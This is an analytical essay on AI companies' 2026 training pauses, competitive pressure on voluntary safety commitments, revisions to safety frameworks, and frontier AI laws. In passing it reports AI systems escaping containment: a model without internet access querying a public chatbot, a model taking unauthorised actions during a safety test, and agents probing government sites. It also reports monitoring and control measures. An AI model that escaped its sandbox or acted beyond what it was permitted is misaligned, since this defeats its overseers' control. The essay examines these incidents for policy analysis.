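OpenAI already had some warning that its tests could miss bad behaviour. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier, smaller pause, in which the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks. The model had failed in ways that the usual pre-release tests did not catch, and OpenAI used those failures to design new tests. It published this account on 20 July. According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026), OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face the same day.

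After the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could safely resume. In late July it also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI did not make the pause public until 18 August, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then the pause had ended, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

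A written commitment probably did not require the two-week pause. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards during development once a model has "Critical" capabilities, but the pause began before 6 August, when the company concluded that it could not rule these out for its Astra model. It announced this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). But the timing suggests that the attack was the main reason for the pause, and that the framework mostly affected what happened to Astra afterwards.

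Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to pause development at the Critical threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI instead announced that it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. Some of Astra's training and testing continued under the strictest security, while a significant number of other jobs waited. Continuing some work is defensible, because a promise to wait for safeguards need not cover work that already has them. The weakness is that OpenAI decided for itself whether the safeguards were good enough and, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), was also rewriting the framework at the time.

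By 1 September, less than four weeks after the warning of 7 August, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company still planned to release Astra soon, but to limit its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI also has a commercial interest in this kind of release, because it regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, Fortune (2026) reports.

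OpenAI says that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but has not given a total. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is about 0.2 percent of OpenAI's revenue for the quarter to June, which Liu (2026) put at $6.7 billion in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company still expected to launch new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases. Most of the commercial cost would therefore come later, and outsiders may never be able to tell how much of it was due to the pause rather than to other causes of delay.

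The new monitoring could easily reduce OpenAI's output more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored models. If the company had a fixed supply of computing and monitored everything, it would get about a sixth less done, or lose two months of work a year. The actual loss is smaller because OpenAI does not monitor everything, but it continues for as long as the monitoring does.

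These improvements did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an OpenAI model that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send queries to a public chatbot during a test. OpenAI again stopped running its most capable models and paused their training until 1 October. No capability threshold prompted the decision. The company blamed a gap in its network controls and said it would not resume until it had confirmed the repair and done more adversarial testing.

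OpenAI used part of the 11-day pause to work out what evidence it should need before resuming training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI also tightened its security and barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The company has not disclosed what the pause cost. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge.

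Kahn takes the September escape as a sign that the August improvements were insufficient. That is clearly right about containment, but the improvements may still have helped. From what has been reported, the September escape was much less serious than the July attack, and OpenAI disclosed it within five days.

### Anthropic's pauses

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, so its pause had probably already begun when it made that argument. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause followed two incidents the company had disclosed in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions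 during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Anthropic had been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 in all. It also gave safeguard and security work to researchers who normally do pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This is a sensible way to run a pause, because it gives people who want to get back to building models a reason to finish the security work. Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system to block escape attempts as they happen.

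No written commitment seems to have required any of this. PC Gamer reports that Anthropic had earlier dropped its promise to stop training models that cross specific danger thresholds, and promised instead to introduce safeguards and publish its evaluations.

The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November was different because no accident preceded it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI has reached a "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and that developers need to slow down to get through it safely. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as saying that the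 company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January.

Some headlines confused this delay with two other restrictions described in the same essay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a release. It also quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. The company had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Of these measures, the pause in releases is closest to an if-then commitment because it ends when a particular safeguard is good enough, though Anthropic apparently set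 the condition itself and can change it.

Anthropic is using the six weeks to move more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to work on safety and security. It will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one.

Anthropic has not estimated what the delay will cost. Its current models remain on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so it loses only the extra revenue the new model would have earned in those weeks. Liu reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, or about $7.5 billion every six weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue by 20 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, a six-week delay would cost about $1.5 billion.

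Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The rise does not show that investors like delays, because rumours had spread over the same weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic could also afford to wait, having just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

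### How long six weeks is

A delay of a given length means more when capabilities are growing quickly. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task AI can complete grows over a delay of t months by a factor of

2^(t/3.6)

Six weeks is about 0.38 of a doubling time, so on trend, the length of tasks the best model can do would grow by roughly 30 percent. If the best public model could do 27-hour tasks at the start of a six-week delay, the best model could do tasks of about 35 hours by the end.

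| Delay | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause of September 2026 | 11 days | 0.10 | 7% |
| OpenAI's pause of July and August 2026 | 2 weeks | 0.13 | 9% |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | 6 weeks | 0.38 | 30% |
| Anthropic's withholding of Mythos | about 2 months | 0.56 | 47% |

These percentages are rough estimates of how much progress the rest of the industry could make while one developer made none. They overstate how much the developers slowed themselves, because all of them kept making progress. OpenAI continued its other research and product work, and Anthropic can keep improving its methods before pretraining starts. Withholding Mythos delayed public access to a model that already existed, so it may not have slowed research at all.

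Six weeks is enough time for some safety work. Anthropic can now look for weaknesses in a classifier in one or two days, so it could test and retrain one several times before January. It could also tighten access to its weights in that time. But Anthropic is very unlikely to solve in six weeks problems that researchers expect to take years, such as building computer security strong enough to contain much more capable models. Solving one of those would require a far longer delay, which no developer has yet accepted.

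There are reasons to doubt that a developer would voluntarily stop developing AI. In September Nolan described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers would leave for a better model. Both companies kept selling their existing models throughout this period. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

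### Whether the delays prevented harm

In the calculation used earlier, a delay is worthwhile if r, the share of the loss it prevents, is high enough to justify its cost. These cases give some idea of the cost but almost none of r. Nobody has identified an attack or an escape that a delay prevented, though there may have been some, since prevented attacks are hard to detect.

Developers could provide better evidence than they do now. After a pause, a company could publish how many security flaws it found, how many would have let a model escape, and how many it repaired before resuming. It could also report how often the new monitoring stopped a dangerous action that the old system would have missed. These figures would show whether the pause had made the company's systems safer, though they would not prove that it had prevented a catastrophe.

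Without independent reviews, outsiders largely have to trust the company. Liu reports that internet users complained that nobody outside OpenAI could check its security improvements, and that other laboratories might learn to blame safety for training runs that had gone badly. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this, but the complaint about verification is reasonable. Both companies have asked METR to review their summer incidents, which should help.

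Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the summer pauses a good first step but criticised them as "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Less than three weeks before OpenAI's September escape, he told Nolan that companies needed to use the extra time to introduce serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

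Biologists accepted a longer delay in the 1970s, soon after learning to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

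To end the delay, the letter also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American biology, to oversee a study of the risks and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the research could resume under precautions that matched its estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments would still have to wait.

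In 1976 the NIH turned this approach into detailed rules. The rules set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed facilities for the most hazardous work. They also required some experiments to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, which took scientists longer to engineer than they had expected. The system was a kind of if-then commitment, in which the type of experiment determined the safeguards and scientists who lacked them had to wait.

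The moratorium lasted about seven months, and Berg later said that all scientists observed it. At the rate METR currently measures, the length of task AI can complete would almost quadruple in seven months, so pausing AI development for that long would give up far more progress than any developer has given up so far.

It is also hard to show that this delay prevented harm. No known epidemic came from recombinant DNA, but later experiments suggested that scientists had overestimated many of the dangers, and the NIH began to relax its rules within a few years. The delay still looks reasonable because the biologists gave up little, used the time to agree on safeguards, and could loosen the rules when the evidence improved.

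A delay was also easier for the recombinant DNA researchers than it would be for an AI company. They deferred only certain experiments and could continue the rest of their work. The field had almost no commercial products to lose, since Genentech, the company that pioneered the use of recombinant DNA for medicines, did not exist until 1976. Once the NIH issued its rules, a university laboratory that broke them could lose its funding. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, raise their money from investors and customers, who can take it to a faster competitor.

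## How competition weakens voluntary commitments

A company that waits for safeguards risks losing customers, staff and investors to one that does not. This can lead every company to go ahead even when all of them would be better off if they all waited.

### The incentive to go ahead

Suppose two companies have equally good models that both need better safeguards. If both companies release now, or both wait to add the safeguards, the market is worth 10 to each. Waiting costs a company 1. If only one releases now, it takes 4 from the other. Each release without the better safeguards costs both companies 3 on average, through accidents, public anger and the restrictions that follow. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the harm to everyone else.

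| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 9 each | A gets 2, B gets 11 |
| A goes ahead | A gets 11, B gets 2 | 4 each |

Both companies would be better off if both waited, since each would get 9 instead of 4. But A gains 2 by going ahead whatever B does, because it gets 11 instead of 9 if B waits and 4 instead of 2 if B goes ahead. B faces the same choice, so both go ahead and each gets 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

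In general, a company in this position goes ahead if

c + m > h

where c is the cost of waiting, m is the business it would lose to the other company (or take from it), and h is the harm it would suffer from its own release. Here 1 + 4 is more than 3. If m were below 2, because customers were loyal or the company had a long lead, it would wait even if its competitor did not.

Anthropic's latest proposals fit this pattern. Nolan reports that Amodei wants developers to wait two or three months before using a much stronger model to build its successor, but the wait Anthropic will try on its own is only 14 days.

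### What an escape clause does

An escape clause lets a company drop or loosen a commitment if a competitor goes ahead without a similar commitment. This limits what a careful company can lose and can discourage the competitor from going ahead. If A will wait only as long as B does, B's advantage lasts only until A notices. If A takes a fraction f of the period to notice, B gets 11f + 4(1 − f) by going ahead, which is more than the 9 it gets by waiting only if f is above about 71 percent. Two companies that can see what each other is doing can therefore hold each other to a delay, though secret training runs make this much harder.

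A voluntary commitment to wait is harder to sustain with more companies, because one defector releases all the others. If each of five companies has a 90 percent chance of waiting, independently of the others, the chance that all five wait is 59 percent. With ten companies, it is 35 percent. Even a careful company may defect if it thinks its safeguards are good enough.

Companies often justify escape clauses by saying that once a competitor has released a dangerous model, releasing their own adds little risk. This argument is reasonable for weapons advice, because an attacker can use whichever model has the weakest protection, but it is poor for loss of control, because each company's model could cause its own disaster. If five models each had an independent 2 percent chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10 percent. A good escape clause would treat these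 two risks differently.

### What the companies' frameworks promise

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all promised in the Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks, with no exception for competition. Their own frameworks are less strict. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's first Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

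| | On delay | On competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Will delay a model that crosses its automated-research threshold, but only in two situations | The situations are a clear lead, or strong safeguards at every relevant competitor |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Requires safeguards before release at "High" and during development at "Critical" | May lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
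| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Allows general release only after an internal body accepts the safety case | Its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures |
| Meta (February 2025) | Will stop development at "critical" risk and withhold release at "high" risk until it reduces the risk | Counts a risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
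| xAI (August 2025) | Sets maximum failure rates for deployed models, such as answering 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology | Sets these limits without reference to competitors |

Meta's duty to stop depends on its model "uniquely" enabling a catastrophe. This wording works as an unobtrusive escape clause, because the duty may never arise if a competitor's model already enables the same catastrophe.

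OpenAI's clause lets it loosen its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms what the competitor has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and remains more protective than the competitor.

Anthropic's policy has the opposite default. It promises to delay only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or "strong evidence" that all such competitors can make a good case for their safety. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either is true. Its promise to delay when it leads also lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

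Those are the two situations in which a company loses least by waiting. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in a close race against less careful companies, where the pressure to go ahead is greatest. The promise also applies only to models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so it does not cover a model that has crossed only the threshold for novel weapons. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

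### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy was much firmer. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025).

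The policy has had eight revisions, five of them between February and July 2026. The table lists the main changes. "The Trust" is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

| Version | Dropped or weakened | Added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Tests specified in advance and approved by the board; detailed lists of safeguards | Reports on capabilities and safeguards; input from outside experts |
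| 2.1 (March 2025) | Promise to define the next safety level's tests before building models at the current level | Thresholds for state weapons programmes and for two degrees of automated research |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Protection of weights against more kinds of insider | Nothing significant |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Promise to pause regardless of competitors; fixed safeguards for future levels | Regular Risk Reports; a public roadmap of safety goals; promises that depend on competitors |
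| 3.1 (April 2026) | Nothing significant | A statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | Nothing significant | Power for the Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | Threshold for novel weapons | Clearer rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Threshold for automated research; access to unredacted Risk Reports for all staff with regular clearance | Access for at least 200 employees; public notice of every redaction |

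Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December 2026. The company has published marked-up comparisons, or "redlines", for the small revisions since version 3.0. In May 2026 its policy page had no redline for version 3.0 itself, the largest change, so readers had to compare the old and new texts themselves.

Anthropic's reason for that change is essentially the same as the logic of the payoff table. It argues that if one company pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet happened. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened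 competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

People disagree about how much this changed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite argues that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A LessWrong commenter on the post replies that if the promise had always depended on competitors, Anthropic could have said so directly in the policy.

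The commenter has the stronger argument. A footnote in version 2.2 did say that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. But pausing was still the default under that version, with an exception for competition. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has promised to pause only in exceptional circumstances.

### Whether transparency can replace the promise

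*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists nine criticisms of Anthropic that Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, made in October 2026. One is about the rewrite. Another is that the separate compliance framework Anthropic wrote to satisfy California law is weaker and has no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei replied by listing nine decisions of his own that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better, but defended both the rewrite and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility.

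Mowshowitz is harsher. In his second article on version 3.0, he says the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that Anthropic can change the new text at any time. He still expects the policy to have some influence on what the company does.

The best defence of the new policy is that it lets outsiders see more. Every three to six months, Anthropic must explain how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If an important part of its case is that competitors' models are just as dangerous, it must describe how it compares with them, and both the board and the Trust must approve the report. A company that had only promised to pause could keep its promise by quietly deciding that no model had reached the threshold, whereas Anthropic now has to publish an argument that others can challenge, as METR did when it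 found the evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 inadequate.

But Anthropic controls much of what reviewers see and when they see it. The policy requires a full outside review only if a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold, or if the Trust asks for one. Reviewers get 30 days to comment, and by then Anthropic may have approved the report and acted on it. A separate annual review checks whether the company followed its procedures but doesn't judge whether its decisions were sound.

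Amodei acknowledged part of the problem in September, when he said that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* concludes that transparency alone is no longer sufficient because AI is advancing so quickly. Transparency helps outsiders notice a bad decision, but it gives the company a reason to change that decision only if customers, employees or governments act on what they learn.

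### The race to the top

Amodei thinks AI companies will often copy a competitor's safety practices. His strategy for Anthropic is a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that a safety practice is feasible and competitors feel pressure to adopt it. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

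In the payoff table, this adds a reward for waiting, which would have to be worth more than 2 to change either company's decision. A small reward may be enough to get a company to publish a safety framework, since it gives up little by doing so, and OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits Anthropic's policy with prompting both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and with modestly strengthening safeguards. A company gives up far more by delaying for a long time, so praise from job candidates is less likely to be enough.

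Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, which "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic said that China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. A developer that recruits from a different pool of people will also feel little of the pressure that Amodei describes.

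The strategy has another drawback, which Amodei admits. It works best for the leading company, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence, and drawing competitors into both. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still lead on safety, though with less influence.

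In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the competition. He is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. Amodei's November proposals for legislation partly fulfil this duty. They would be more convincing if Anthropic also committed to what it would do if its competitors accepted the same limits, as its policy already does for a few extreme cases.

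### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI's first framework, published as a trial version in December 2023, allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing one only if the risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 revision removed the lower levels and instead made the test whether safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It also moved persuasion from the framework's main dangers to other company policies, and added the clause about competitors.

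The 2025 text is clearer about which safeguards a model needs, but it gives OpenAI more discretion to decide whether they are adequate. That discretion mattered in August 2026, when Astra approached the Critical level while OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The rewrite may have been an honest response to new evidence, since the July attack had exposed dangers that the old tests missed. But it also meant that OpenAI was revising the rules while they applied to its most valuable unreleased model. The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September could be stricter than a capability threshold, because the developer would have to show that training is safe before continuing. It would be stricter only if someone other than the developer could reject the documentation.

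### How well companies keep their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) is the most direct study of compliance, and it examines an earlier set of promises that companies made in 2023. It uses a detailed scoring guide based on eight commitments to score the public disclosures of 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was slightly above half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

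A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence. Some companies may have had good security but kept the details secret, which they have reasons to do. But a promise that nobody can check gives competitors little reassurance, and in the payoff table each company needs to know that the others are waiting.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Nearly all the frameworks failed to specify which capabilities would cause the company to pause development. Some of the criteria may suit nuclear plants better than AI models, but this omission matters for any if-then commitment, because a company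 that hasn't said when it would pause can continue development without clearly breaking its promise.

Companies have also missed simple deadlines. xAI had only a draft framework when the Seoul pledge came due in February 2025. It said it would publish an updated version within three months, but took about six. Anthropic's review of its first year under its policy found that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had changed an autonomy test without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required an update. These were minor lapses, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting them. Nobody can yet judge whether companies will keep their most important promise, to stop when stopping is expensive, because they have usually revised such promises before anyone could test them.

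### Whether a revisable promise is worth having

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends commitments that companies expect to revise. He compares them to early versions of software, which a company releases with known faults and improves through use. He argues that mature risk management could take decades to develop and that some questions may have no good answer until dangerous models exist, so the realistic alternative to a vague early commitment is usually no commitment. He suggests that critics focus less on a framework's lack of rigour and more on how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the open questions it lists.

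A promise is supposed to bind a company even when keeping it hurts the company. If the company can rewrite it at that point, the promise is only a prediction of what the company would have chosen anyway, and competitors who understand this will not wait because of it.

The record considerably supports Karnofsky's view on preparation. Anthropic considers its old policy a success as a "forcing function" that made teams do work they would otherwise have put off, and its biological safeguards were ready when Claude Opus 4 needed them. Public goals may have the same effect. Anthropic's roadmap set a demanding date for automating its search for jailbreaks, which the company was only moderately confident it could meet, and it finished almost three months early.

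The record supports the objection about delay. Eight revisions in under three years look like rapid improvement by Karnofsky's measure, and several did correct real mistakes. But we can't tell from the number of revisions whether the rules became better or just more convenient. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it first had to meet it. Two weeks after saying that it was becoming harder to rule out an important threshold, it removed its promise to pause. Competition can explain such changes even if everyone involved is honest, because people look harder for faults in a rule when it is about to put them at a disadvantage.

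The long delays of 2026 complicate this. Anthropic stopped some training and later postponed its next model after dropping its promise to do so, which means a company can evidently wait without having promised to. But those decisions followed serious incidents or came from a company that was in a position to wait, and competitors could not have counted on them in advance.

Companies could keep the freedom to revise their commitments without being able to weaken them to release a particular model. For example, a company could tighten its rules at any time but apply looser rules only to models whose training began after it announced the change. Competitors would then have months of warning before the company released a model under looser rules. The company could still abandon this restriction, but it would have to do so openly and for a model it had already built.

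## Turning voluntary commitments into law

If a company can abandon its own commitment, its competitors have little reason to delay their models. A law can give them a stronger reason because it binds every company it covers at the same time, and none of them can loosen it to release a particular model. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had laws on frontier AI. The state laws rely on disclosure, while the EU law also lets officials take a dangerous model off the market.

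### Karnofsky's sequence

Karnofsky proposed reaching regulation in stages. Companies would first try if-then commitments and learn which tests and safeguards worked. Standards bodies would turn the best practices into common standards, and outside auditors would check companies against them. Governments would then make the proven parts compulsory. Voluntary commitments come first because a company can correct a bad threshold in weeks, while a legislature may take years.

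Companies experimented, but governments legislated before anyone had agreed on standards. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, when only a few companies had safety frameworks. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, partly because the technical standards those rules depended on were not ready.

Three American states took a shortcut by writing the companies' own frameworks into law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on this approach, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Karnofsky expected outside audits to come before regulation, but they may now depend on it, since reviewers such as METR mostly see what a company agrees to show them.

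### What the rules require

| | Who is covered | What triggers a duty | Can it delay a model? | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Reaching the threshold, or designation by the Commission | Yes, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
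| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Risk levels that each company defines | Yes, a signatory must not proceed while it judges the risk unacceptable | None of its own | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Releasing a model, or a serious incident | No | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
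| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Training or deploying a frontier model | No | None | Signed on 29 September 2026 |

The EU's maximum fine is far larger than California's. For a company with revenue of $65 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's rate in July, the EU's maximum would be nearly $2 billion. California's is $1 million, which the company takes in every eight minutes. A fine that small will not make a company give up a valuable release, though it can still matter if it brings bad publicity or a lawsuit.

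The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, has no penalty for companies that break it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and have a board committee oversee the whole process. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

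*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices. The accord goes further than the Seoul pledge by calling for an outside auditor, but it has no thresholds and no delay clause, so a company could release a model even if the auditor found that its controls had failed. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

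### Who sets the tripwire

California's SB 53 makes AI companies' safety commitments enforceable by requiring each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk by the harm involved, which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Each company still decides which capabilities would create such a risk and what it will do about them.

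This gives a company a reason to promise less. Anthropic's compliance framework for California, which Calvin criticised as weaker than its main policy, looks like an example. It is also hard for the state to prove a violation when a company can choose vague wording and then interpret it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had complied.

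A law can instead set the limit itself. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after agreeing on amendments that removed this bar and brought the bill close to California's law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes California's law, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

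The EU's approach is somewhere between voluntary commitments and law. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must assess four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories can't leave out cyberattacks, although Anthropic's own policy does. They still define their own risk levels, but they must justify them to the Commission's AI Office and agree not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. This is the nearest thing to an if-then commitment with legal backing. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show another way that it complies with the AI Act.

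None of these laws contains a tripwire as specific as Karnofsky's example of a novice with $50,000. That is probably wise, because companies have often found mistakes in their own thresholds. A legislature could require tripwires but let an agency set them, so that companies wouldn't make the decision and corrections wouldn't each need a new law.

### How the rules try to avoid needless delay

All these laws cover models based on the computing power used to train them, because developers can estimate it before training begins. Most small companies and university researchers use far less than the limit. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, and becomes a worse one as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate in Anthropic's example of normal progress, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about a tenth of that in two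 years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model without coming under the law.

EU rules allow for the possibility that the threshold misclassifies a model. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. California can change its thresholds only by passing a new law.

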